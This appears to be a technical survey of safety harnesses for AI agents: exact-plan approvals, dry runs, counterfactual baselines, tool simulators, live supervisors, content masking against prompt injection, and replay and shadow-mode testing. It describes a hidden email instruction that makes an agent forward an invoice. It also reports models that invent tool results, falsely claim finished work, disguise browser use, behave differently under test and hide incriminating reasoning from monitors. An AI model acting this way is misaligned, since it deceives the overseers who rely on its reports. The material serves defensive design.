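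How the harness responds to a conflict matters as much as the check that detects it. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents acting on the same virtual machine. The first intends to destroy it permanently, and the second intends to replace it by destroying and recreating it. If the second agent destroys the machine first, the first agent's attempt fails, but that agent keeps retrying and eventually destroys the replacement. This could happen even if both agents started from accurate previews. After a conflict, the harness should therefore discard the old approval and request a new preview. Resending the same action with an updated version number would pass the check but defeat its purpose.

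Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a system that plans each operation from a snapshot and checks it again against the current shared state before sending it to the cloud provider. It also records what each agent is trying to achieve, so an agent whose request fails can learn that another agent has a conflicting aim, which it couldn't learn from a version check alone.

Approval should apply only to the exact plan the user approved. One way to ensure this is with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the underlying text changes. The harness computes the hash from the action's arguments, the preview and the versions of the affected objects, and stores it with the user's approval. Just before execution, it recomputes the hash from the pending action and the current versions, and cancels the approval if the two don't match. The approval should also expire after a set time, and it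 should work only once so that the agent can't use it to repeat a payment.

In the account example, suppose the corrected statement matches 312 rows. The approved plan should list those 312 account numbers. If the agent reran the statement after approval, it could delete unreviewed accounts that had become stale in the meantime. Instead, the harness deletes only the listed accounts that still meet the condition, and commits only if it has deleted all 312. If one customer logs in while the plan is awaiting approval, the total falls to 311, the harness rolls back the deletion and the user gets a new preview.

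### Services with no preview

Many outside services offer neither a preview nor a test copy. Even a system with good dry-run support can have gaps. For example, Kubernetes has an experimental option, off by default, that forces the deletion of corrupt objects. This option skips the usual safeguards and can't be used in a dry run.

A harness can build a partial preview of an action from things it can check. Before an email goes out, the harness can expand the mailing list, fill in the template and show the exact message with the number of recipients. Before a payment, it can look up the payee, the balance and any earlier payment for the same invoice. These checks catch wrong names, wrong amounts and duplicates, but they can't show how the other party will respond.

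Some services divide an action into a provisional step and a final one. An email program can save a draft, and a payment company can often authorise a card payment before collecting the money. Authorisation returns the bank's actual decision, which a local preview can't provide. But it may have the side effect of reserving the customer's money for a while, so the harness must cancel the authorisation if the user rejects the payment.

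If an action consists of many similar parts, the agent can carry out one part and check the result before continuing. Sending a newsletter to one willing recipient would reveal a broken link before 4,000 people received it. The trial is a real action with limited harm, so it needs approval like any other. This method doesn't help with a single large transfer, where a person has to decide from the partial preview whether to make the payment.

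### Adding a dry run to a tool

For a tool without a dry run, the most reliable approach is to divide its code into two functions. A planning function turns the agent's request into a list of specific changes, and an execution function accepts only such a list. For a file deletion, the planning function would expand every shortcut and wildcard into full paths, and the execution function would delete those paths. A developer could build this as follows:

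1. Use the same code for the preview and the real run up to the point of writing. If the preview has its own copy of the logic, the two will diverge as people update the tool.
2. Find every other component that the planning function calls. If one of them might change something and has no preview of its own, reject the dry run.
3. Make the preview the default, and require proof of approval before execution. A forgotten option then produces an unwanted preview instead of an unwanted change.
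4. Return the changes as structured data, with the old and new values, the values still unknown and the effects that the preview doesn't cover.
5. Run the preview and the real action on disposable data and compare the results, repeating the comparison whenever the tool changes.

The fourth step lets programs as well as people check the result. HashiCorp's policy software, for example, checks the planned values in a Terraform plan against a company's rules, so the company can automatically block any plan that would destroy a production database.

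An agent's description of what its action will do comes from the same understanding of the task that produced the action, so it can repeat the same mistake. The agent that wrote `OR` in the deletion would probably say that the statement removes about 300 unused trial accounts, because that is what the user requested. The database applies the condition to the actual rows and finds 14,212. A prompt injection can also shape the agent's description. The harness should therefore pass the tool's preview directly to the reviewer, without the agent summarising it. The agent's account is still useful beside the preview, because a difference between the two shows that the agent has misunderstood something.

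In the planning modes of coding products such as Claude Code and Cursor, the agent reads the project, writes a plan in ordinary language and waits for the user's approval before editing files. This is a good way to catch a misunderstood request, but the plan only describes what the agent intends to do, and no tool has computed the effects. A user may reasonably approve "remove the obsolete cache files" before the agent has chosen a command, and the command it chooses may also delete other files. Approval of the plan should therefore cover only the goal and the general method, and the harness should still preview each risky command once its exact arguments are known.

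## Counterfactual checks on a single pending action

A preview can show exactly what an action would change without showing whether the agent should take it. Blocking a customer's bank card is a sensible response to theft but a bad one to an unusual purchase that the customer really made. To judge a pending action, a reviewer has to compare its likely result with the result of something else the agent could do, and the verdict depends on which alternative the reviewer chooses.

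### Forecasts and strict counterfactuals

The comparison can only be between forecasts, because the action hasn't happened yet. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* explains the limitation with the ladder of causation, a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that separates three kinds of question. For an agent that manages a website, they might be:

- **Observation:** What usually follows when a server restarts?
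- **Intervention:** What will happen if the agent restarts this server now?
- **Counterfactual:** The agent restarted the server and the site went down. Would the site have stayed up without the restart?

In the paper's example, a car is approaching an intersection when a red car emerges from a side street. The researchers ask what the camera would have recorded if the first car had accelerated. A model that receives only the earlier footage and the new action can produce a convincing video with no red car, because nothing in that footage showed one coming. When the researchers reran the scene in a driving simulator with the first car accelerating, the red car still appeared.

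A strict counterfactual avoids this error in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances from everything observed, including what happened after the action. The website's logs might show that a disk had been failing since the morning.
2. Change the action and keep those circumstances. The disk is still failing, but the agent doesn't restart the server.
3. Predict the result. The site would probably have gone down later that day anyway.

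Yang and colleagues use an example to show why separate forecasts for each action can't be used to work out how often a switch would do harm. Let U be a hidden circumstance drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let higher outcomes be better. In Model 1, actions a and b both produce the outcome U. In Model 2, action a produces U and action b produces −U. Because the distribution of U is symmetric around 0, both models forecast that same distribution for each action. No amount of data about what follows each action could therefore distinguish the two models.

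Switching from a to b never changes the outcome in Model 1, but in Model 2 it changes the outcome by −2U. Under Model 2, switching therefore makes the outcome worse half the time, and worse by more than one unit about 31% of the time.

A harness can still run both actions under the same simulated circumstances, which makes the comparison less noisy. But its estimate of how often switching would do harm then depends on the simulator's assumptions about how hidden circumstances affect each action. Yang and colleagues propose a cautious rule under which a robot keeps its current plan unless the alternative is better on average and its chance of doing worse in the same circumstances stays below a set limit. They describe experiments to test the rule but report no results.

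Once the action has run, the strict form can help a developer determine whether any available action could have prevented a failure, and so decide what to change.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a bank's agent sees a suspicious payment and proposes to block the customer's card. There is a 30% chance that a thief is using the card, and a successful thief would take $2,000. Blocking the card stops the theft but leaves the customer without a card for several days, a harm the bank values at $60. The agent could also do nothing, or hold this one payment and text the customer. The bank's staff would normally phone the customer first, which costs $10 in staff time and lets one theft in ten succeed in the meantime.

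| Baseline | Expected cost of the baseline | Blocking the card, at $60, compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $600 | Saves $540 |
| Hold the payment and text the customer (the safest alternative) | $20, for delay and the few thefts that still succeed | Costs $40 more |
| Phone the customer first (what a person would have done) | $70 | Saves $10 |

The forecast for blocking the card is the same in every row, but the verdict changes from a large benefit to a needless burden to a slight improvement on current practice. A harness that only compares the action with doing nothing would approve the block without evaluating the less burdensome option.

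Doing nothing is a good baseline for finding side effects, because any difference from it is a consequence of the action. It is less useful for choosing between actions, since almost any response to an emergency is better than none. Comparing with the safest alternative catches actions that are more drastic than necessary, but someone has to list the alternatives, and the safest one may achieve less of what the user asked for. What a person would have done is the natural baseline when an organisation is deciding whether to delegate a task. It is also the hardest to estimate, because records cover only the cases staff handled, which may have been easier or harder than the agent's.

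The do-nothing baseline comes from research on impact measures, which penalise an artificial agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the situations an agent could still bring about after an action with those it could have brought about after doing nothing. Breaking a vase puts every situation with an intact vase out of reach, so the agent is penalised. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) gives the agent additional goals and measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them. For goal i, the change is |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|, where Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is how well the agent could expect to do on that goal after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means taking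 no action. Deleting the only copy of a file reduces the agent's ability to achieve every goal that needs the file.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If the baseline is the state just before the action, the comparison attributes changes to the agent that would have happened anyway, such as a payment scheduled for that evening. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never started work, the comparison misses the benefit of some useful actions. For example, if an agent took a database offline for maintenance and is about to bring it back, that action would show no benefit, because the database never went offline in the baseline. For a pending action, the best baseline is usually one in which the agent skips this one call and everything else continues, because the agent's earlier calls have already taken effect.

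### Simulating the tools

If a tool has no preview and copying the system is impractical, a world model can supply the forecasts. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that researchers disagree on what counts as a world model. Here, the model only has to predict a tool's response to a call.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator that needs only the written descriptions of the tools. Their method for using it, GATS, lets the agent rehearse a task before it touches the real tools. Suppose the user asks the agent to create a folder called `temp` inside the folder `document` and move a report into it. The rehearsal has five steps:

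1. **Check the arguments.** Fixed rules confirm that the tool exists, that the call includes every required argument and that each value has the right type. A language model then looks for errors that the rules can't express, such as passing "Apple Inc." to a stock-price tool that expects the ticker symbol AAPL.
2. **Simulate the reply.** A language model writes a reply in the tool's format, consistent with the results of earlier calls.
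3. **Update the state.** A language model keeps a short written record of what the calls have changed. If the agent created `temp` in the wrong place, the record shows the folder beside `document` instead of inside it.
4. **Give a verdict.** A judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the calls, the replies and the recorded state.
5. **Retry.** If the attempt fails, the agent receives the judge's objections and starts again from the original state, up to three times. If an attempt passes, the harness adds its plan to the user's request, and the agent carries out the task with the real tools.

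If every attempt fails, the agent still goes ahead without a plan, so GATS guides the agent but doesn't block anything. A developer who wanted a safety check would have to make repeated failure stop the agent or bring in a person. The harness would also have to compare the agent's real calls with the rehearsed ones, because even when a plan passes, the agent can depart from it if the real tools return different results.

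The argument check recognised every correct call and caught every syntactic error, such as a missing argument or a wrong data type. Depending on the model that did the checking, it caught 63% to 71% of semantic errors, in which the call has the right form but the wrong content. Semantic errors are probably more dangerous than syntactic ones, because a real tool usually rejects a malformed call without changing anything but will carry out a well-formed call with the wrong value.

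Zhang and colleagues tested the judge on GPT-4o's solutions to a set of multi-step tasks, using the benchmark's own checker to establish which had succeeded. With replies from the real tools, the judge correctly labelled 96.7% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures. With simulated replies, it correctly labelled 91.3% of the successes and the same share of failures as before, so it rejected more good solutions without accepting more bad ones.

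The judge still approved one in eight of the wrong plans. GPT-4o solves about 61% of these tasks without help, so among 100 first attempts the judge would approve roughly 56 of the 61 correct plans and 5 of the 39 wrong ones. About 8% of the plans it approved would be wrong.

On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use, GATS raised GPT-4o's overall score from 76.93% to 84.62%. The published category scores show that nearly half of the gain came from multi-step tasks, where the score rose from 61% to 72%. About a third came from tasks where none of the available tools was suitable and the right response was to call none. Rehearsal seems to have been good at preventing pointless calls. The newer GPT-5.5 gained about as much on hard multi-step tasks (60% to 65.5%) as on the benchmark overall (75.63% to 81.11%).

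Most of the benefit on multi-step tasks depended on the judge's verdict. When the researchers replaced the judge with a rule that passed any attempt containing a tool call, GPT-4o's score on these tasks fell from 72% to 61.5%, almost the same as with no rehearsal. On simple tasks, allowing three retries increased the average duration from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1 cent to 2.6 cents, although the first retry brought most of the improvement.

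These scores measure how many tasks the agent completes. They give only indirect evidence about safety, because reading the wrong file and deleting the wrong file each count as one failed task.

Gecko also has no access to facts that appear only in the live data. If an agent rehearsed the faulty deletion of 14,212 trial accounts, Gecko would return an invented row count, possibly the 300 that everyone expected from the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend running read-only tools for real and simulating only the tools that change something. They did this for an airline booking benchmark, where 6 of the 12 tools only read data. For the faulty deletion, a real query that counted the matching rows would expose the error before the simulated deletion began.

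### Why a good simulator may not be enough

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* argues that developers should judge a simulator by whether it improves an agent's decisions, and warns that one that makes wrong predictions with high confidence can be worse than none. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a simulator will improve decisions, because a world model can predict the normal course of events well and still get the effects of a different action wrong.

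Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a direct test of a robot's world model. They change an action slightly and measure the resulting change in the real outcome, Δ. The model predicts a change Δ̂, and its error is the size of Δ̂ − Δ divided by the size of Δ. They trained one version of a model on successful demonstrations and another on the same kind of demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The two versions predicted the next state about equally well, but the version trained with noise was about 16% better at predicting the effect of a changed action when the robot pushed a cube and about 48% better when it inserted a peg.

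This small study had two tasks, but the reason for its result probably applies to software too. When a simulator is trained on records of ordinary, successful work, its training data includes few of the unusual actions that most need testing. Developers can run the same kind of check on any tool they can reset, by executing two different calls from the same starting state and seeing whether the simulator predicts the difference.

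Even a perfect simulator is useful only if the agent consults it and understands the answer. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that process images and text the option of simulating an action before taking it. On the tasks that were questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator, and five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of the questions. Agents also misused about 15% of the predictions they received.

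The other tasks required a series of actions, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, moving objects with a robot arm or pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Here the simulator was an exact clone of the environment, so any failure had to come from how the agents used its predictions. The share of episodes in which a model consulted the clone at least once ranged from 6.6% to 99.6%. Access to the clone lowered average success for six of the nine models, made no difference to one and slightly helped two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When the researchers instructed the models to simulate every action before taking it, average success fell for all nine, with GPT-5 dropping from 47% to 38%.

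Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to agents that repeated actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, which could confirm a mistaken belief. The researchers suggest that agents propose several possibilities and simulate each one. This would turn the simulation into a comparison with a baseline.

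Some of the loss under forced simulation probably came from the turn limit. Each episode was limited to 15 turns, and simulated actions counted toward that limit. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in episodes that averaged 14.4 turns, which left it about two real actions. On the frozen lake, where GPT-5 needed fewer than two simulations per episode, forced simulation raised its success from 77% to 91%. The experiment is good evidence that these models chose badly when and what to simulate, but weaker evidence that simulation itself did harm. The models are also older than today's best, which may handle the choice better.

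In GATS, the harness starts the simulation, a separate judge interprets the result, and simulating doesn't use up the agent's real turns. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found improvements where Qian and colleagues found losses, although the tasks were also very different. An agent that is confident in a mistaken action is unlikely to request the simulation that would reveal the mistake, so for a safety check, the harness should simulate every irreversible call and its baseline, then send the difference to whoever decides.

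### Whether an intervention would help

A second model can supervise the agent and decide whether to stop a pending action. To be useful, it must recognise that the agent's work is going wrong and propose something better in time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this in a simulated online shop where small AI models handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock.

Before each irreversible action, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, the supervisor saw the work so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or replace it with one other action, but could intervene only once per run. It didn't know whether the run would succeed.

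To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state before the pending action, executed the replacement and let the original agent finish the task. They did this five times, then did the same with the agent's original action as the baseline. The score is the difference between the two success rates, minus 5 percentage points for interrupting.

The baseline is necessary because an agent can make different choices each time it runs. When the researchers restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the baseline, a supervisor that changed nothing would have received credit for those recoveries.

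Five supervisors each watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs (percentage points) | Interventions in the 25 successful runs | Net score over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
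| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

Every supervisor intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they were good at detecting that something was wrong. Choosing the right moment and replacement was harder, and even the best supervisor raised success on those runs by less than half. The two highest scores, which are too close to rank, came from comparatively small models that also did the most reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about ten checks per run, generating about 59,000 tokens (pieces of text).

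Canale and Soulis also showed four of these models the complete record of each failed run, told them it had failed and asked for one correction. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised live. In live supervision it tended to intervene early and have the agent read a document or an order, which left the important decision to an agent that could still get it wrong. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two roles. The evidence is limited to one model, but it suggests that developers shouldn't choose a live supervisor based on how well it corrects failed runs afterwards.

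An intervention can also do harm. In one failed run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Most models corrected the email, and the agent then usually succeeded. One model instead changed the preceding refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed all five times after that change but succeeded three times out of five with the original refund. Without this comparison, the change would have looked merely useless.

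In the test, 71% of runs were heading for failure, far more than most organisations would accept from an agent at work. Supervision becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more reliable. With GPT-6 Luna's results, an intervention gains about 28 points on a failing run after subtracting the interruption penalty, while supervision loses an average of about 0.8 points on a successful run. Supervision would then be worthwhile only if more than about 3% of runs were failing, before counting the cost of the supervisor itself. The real threshold is uncertain because false alarms were measured on only 25 successful runs. Two of those runs had false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%.

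False alarms did little damage in this shop because the agent usually went on to complete the task. In other settings, the replacement action could be irreversible, so it should go through the same tests as the action it replaces. The results also come from a single simulated business, and one agent accounted for 41 of the 62 failures. Because the agents made honest mistakes, the results don't show how well a supervisor would catch an agent following an attacker's instructions.

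### Rerunning the agent with untrusted content masked

A harness can test for such instructions by checking whether the agent would have proposed the same call without some piece of untrusted content. This counterfactual is about the agent's decision, which has already happened, so the harness has a record of all its inputs.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread emails, and the agent proposes to forward an invoice to an unknown address. One of the emails may contain a hidden instruction to do this. The harness can check as follows:

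1. Pause the pending call and mark which parts of the agent's input came from outside, such as web pages, emails and files from strangers.
2. Copy the input and replace the suspect email with a neutral placeholder of the same format.
3. Ask the model for its next tool call, without executing anything.
4. Repeat this several times with the masked input and several times with the original, and compare how often the forwarding call appears.

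The reruns with the original input serve the same purpose as the baseline in *ReplayRCA*. A single rerun could differ by chance, but if the call appears in nine of ten reruns with the email and in none of ten without it, the email almost certainly caused the call.

Outside content can cause a call without being an attack. If the user asks the agent to pay an attached invoice, masking the invoice will also stop the payment, because the agent no longer knows whom to pay. Blocking every call that depends on outside content would make the agent useless for work with documents.

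Masking the user's request helps to separate the two cases. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *MELON*, which keeps the outside content, replaces the user's request with a neutral task and checks whether the agent still makes a similar call. The two masks together give a clearer answer than either one:

| Pending call | With the outside content masked | With the user's request masked | Likely explanation |
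|---|---|---|---|
| Forward an invoice to a stranger | Disappears | Remains | The email gave the instruction |
| Pay the attached invoice | Disappears | Disappears | The user gave the instruction and the invoice supplied the details |
| Delete old drafts, as the user asked | Remains | Disappears | The user gave the instruction |

An attacker can still exploit the second row. A forged invoice with the attacker's account number would produce the same pattern as a genuine one, because the user did ask for a payment. The harness needs to check the account number separately, such as by comparing it with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

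Masking can also fail if the content influenced the agent several steps earlier. By the time of the pending call, the agent may have copied the attacker's instruction into its own plan, where it remains after the harness masks the original email. The harness then has to rerun the agent from the point where the email first entered. During the rerun, the agent may make tool calls that it didn't make in the original run, and the harness would have to simulate their results. Masking one document also changes nothing if another contains the same instruction. Masking all outside content at once avoids this problem but doesn't show which document was responsible.

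Rerunning each version of the input ten times adds at least 20 model calls to one decision, so a harness would normally reserve this check for irreversible calls made after the agent has read untrusted content. The check also doesn't test whether a call is a good idea. A faulty deletion that the agent devised from the user's own request would pass every masking test. Wrong actions by the model contributed to far more of Zhong and colleagues' reports than prompt injection did.

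## Replay and shadow mode for assessing a whole agent

Masking an email or simulating a refund tests one pending call. A developer who is about to replace one model with another needs to know how often the new agent would misbehave across thousands of tasks. Replay takes these tasks from records of past work, which are a realistic sample, while shadow mode uses live work. A developer can also estimate the new agent's results by reweighting the old agent's recorded results.

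### How replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the version that OpenAI uses, called Deployment Simulation:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep everything up to and including the sampled message, and delete what followed, including the old model's response.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
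3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grading model with fixed instructions label every response for each tracked behaviour. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real responses and compare the results with the forecast.

If the grader finds 40 false claims of finished work among 200,000 new responses, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The fifth step also gives the developer a record of past errors, which helps them decide how far to trust the next forecast.

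Developers more commonly test a new model on prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI builds one such set from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic. A model that fails 10% of the difficult prompts might fail one in a thousand ordinary requests, or one in a million.

Deployment Simulation stops after one response because the user's next recorded message was a reply to the old model. Continuing would require simulating the user. In preliminary experiments with chat, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

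The choice of simulated user probably matters more for an agent that has to ask people for facts. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) had 19 people answer a planning agent's questions in 79 sessions, and found that a language model with a simple prompt answered differently from them. If a user mentions a missing fact while rejecting a plan, for example, the agent can repair the plan without asking a question, so its score depends partly on how much information the simulated user volunteers. The researchers used the recorded sessions to build a simulated user that behaves more like the participants.

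### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing identifying information. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, eleven were kinds of harmful content, and the other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done.

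The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts, which could not have been influenced by the outcomes but came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

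According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times per 100,000 responses, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger than that. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the range, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
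|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Someone who assumed that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3, a much smaller error than the simulation's. But they would have missed the tripling of false reports about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

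The real rate of a behaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). These cases come from three releases and cover only harmful content, because OpenAI has no difficult prompts for the other behaviours. Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts were on extremism, where no model gave them an unsafe answer, so the prompts showed no change.

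For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the published results show that the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts did so in 9 of 14. Neither is clearly better than chance. Replay's advantage is in detecting large changes, but the evidence for this is only 13 cases.

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would forecast better than assuming that nothing changes. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on the average score that the team had registered in advance. It was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed a lot and 3 of the other 9. Developers can't tell beforehand which behaviours will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it does well. It can still warn them of a problem, which assuming no change can never do.

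To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own recorded conversations. Apart from chance, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it ran the model through different software from what serves real users. It has since fixed this, but will need forecasts for later releases to measure how much the fix helped.

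Replay can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages. A service that handles ten million messages a day could therefore have 50 cases a day of something that replay missed. That may be tolerable for a rude reply but not for a deleted database. For rare, serious failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, in which people or models try to provoke them.

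The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because they ran the search in hindsight and the behaviour was fairly common.

A model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested, and replay makes this harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as evaluations. It mostly responded to obvious formatting, such as exam-style questions. Real work can also look suspicious, and a reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the examples of a tool that returns an error and a file that has changed since the model last read it.

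### Replaying an agent that uses tools

A coding agent's next step depends on files, servers and earlier tool results, which the text of the conversation only partly records. Giving an unreleased agent the real tools could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model write the tools' replies, much as *Gecko* does when an agent rehearses a single task.

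They began with about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. All came from the part of the traffic for which the team had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 took over as the agent, and GPT-5.4 wrote the tool replies with the help of four sources:

- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including a temporary failure of some service.
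- **The code as it stood at the time, in a container.** The simulator can execute any command that needs no network or other outside state, and return the real output.
- **A database of past tool calls and replies.** It shows the simulator what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

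To measure realism, the researchers gave a GPT-5.4-based judge the shared beginning of a run and two continuations, one real and one simulated. The judge labeled the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time without the four sources and 49.5% of the time with all four. Chance would be 50%. Each source tested improved realism on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

A simulated reply can look realistic and still be wrong, like an invented row count for the faulty deletion of trial accounts. GPT-5.4, replayed on its own recorded work, misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, which is better evidence that the simulation is accurate than realistic replies are. OpenAI describes the two sets of rates as only just within each other's margin of error. This check is easier than a real forecast, because a model that repeats its own work will often make the recorded calls,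 for which the simulator has the true replies. A new agent that takes a different approach gets more invented replies, and its unfamiliar actions most need testing.

OpenAI now uses the method when it releases agents. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some simulator errors will affect both models and cancel out, so the comparison is probably more reliable than either count. However, the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, part of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

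Smaller companies can replay their own records. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes an agent that helps home-care agencies find caregivers for unfilled shifts. The system records every decision, and the developers replay the records through the same code that prepares the live model's input. Using the same code avoids the kind of mismatch that OpenAI suspects in its own forecasts.

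The developers wanted to replace the model with a smaller one, so they measured how often each candidate repeated the recorded decisions. No model did so more than 91.3% of the time, including a rerun of the model that the smaller one was learning to copy. A candidate that disagrees with 9% of the records may therefore be no different from the old model. Before judging a candidate, a developer should replay the old model against its own records to measure how much disagreement is due to chance. The rates cover only the 880 of 1,604 test cases that fitted within the smaller model's input limit, so they exclude the longest cases.

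### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live inputs and reads live data, but the harness records any call that would change something instead of carrying it out. The person or system in charge does the work as usual, and a reviewer later compares what they did with the agent's recorded calls. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this for high-risk uses in clinical software, since a wrong output can't harm a patient if nobody acts on it. Because the agent reads from the real system, testers don't need to simulate the data it reads.

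The harness should block writes by giving the agent read-only credentials, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to write. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, recommend a similar arrangement to small companies as a way to build trust in an agent. Their "read-first" agent can search, compare and draft but can't write to the company's systems. They report no field results.

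The record is hardest to interpret after the first blocked action. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel. The agent would send a replacement, but the employee in charge issues a refund:

| Step | In the shadow record | With the agent in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | The agent reads the real order | The agent reads the real order |
| 2. Put things right | The agent proposes a replacement, the harness blocks it, and the employee issues a refund | The warehouse sends a replacement or reports that it has none |
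| 3. Write to the customer | The agent sees the refund and drafts an email about it | The agent emails a tracking number or looks for another solution |

The proposal in step 2 is good evidence, because the agent made it from the real order. The draft in step 3 responds to a situation that the employee created, so even if it is excellent, a reviewer can't tell from it how the agent would have coped with an empty warehouse.

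In the earlier notation, the agent would have continued from T(s, a), but the live system moved to T(s, b), where b is the employee's action. The rest of the record is valid only if the difference between these two states doesn't affect anything the agent sees later. Suppose the agent and the employee choose equivalent actions 95% of the time. After ten actions that change something, about 60% of records would still follow the agent's path, and after twenty, about 36%. Those records would also be the easier cases, because the agent and the employee agreed at every step.

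Many agents work in short stretches, which limits this problem. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 68% of the deployed agents they studied take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and some of those steps will only read data. For longer tasks, a reviewer can score each proposal only as the next action in the actual situation. A developer who wants to see the whole task can stop following the record at the first important disagreement and let the agent continue in an isolated copy.

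*Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a shadow-mode test of Nous, a checker that decides whether to block an agent's tool calls. Nous ran alongside an existing set of rules for more than 11 days in a live system with several agents. It checked 30,204 calls, and its decisions matched those of the existing rules on 99.47% of them.

A checker that simply copied the rules would have reached 100%, so the roughly 160 disagreements are more informative than that figure. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had allowed, mostly cases where an agent read data and then sent it to someone outside the owner's trusted circle. In four other cases, it would have blocked a message to a legitimate internal address. The developer of Nous reviewed a sample of the 157 and judged the flags correct, but already knew Nous's decisions. An independent reviewer who didn't know which system had made each decision would provide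 better evidence.

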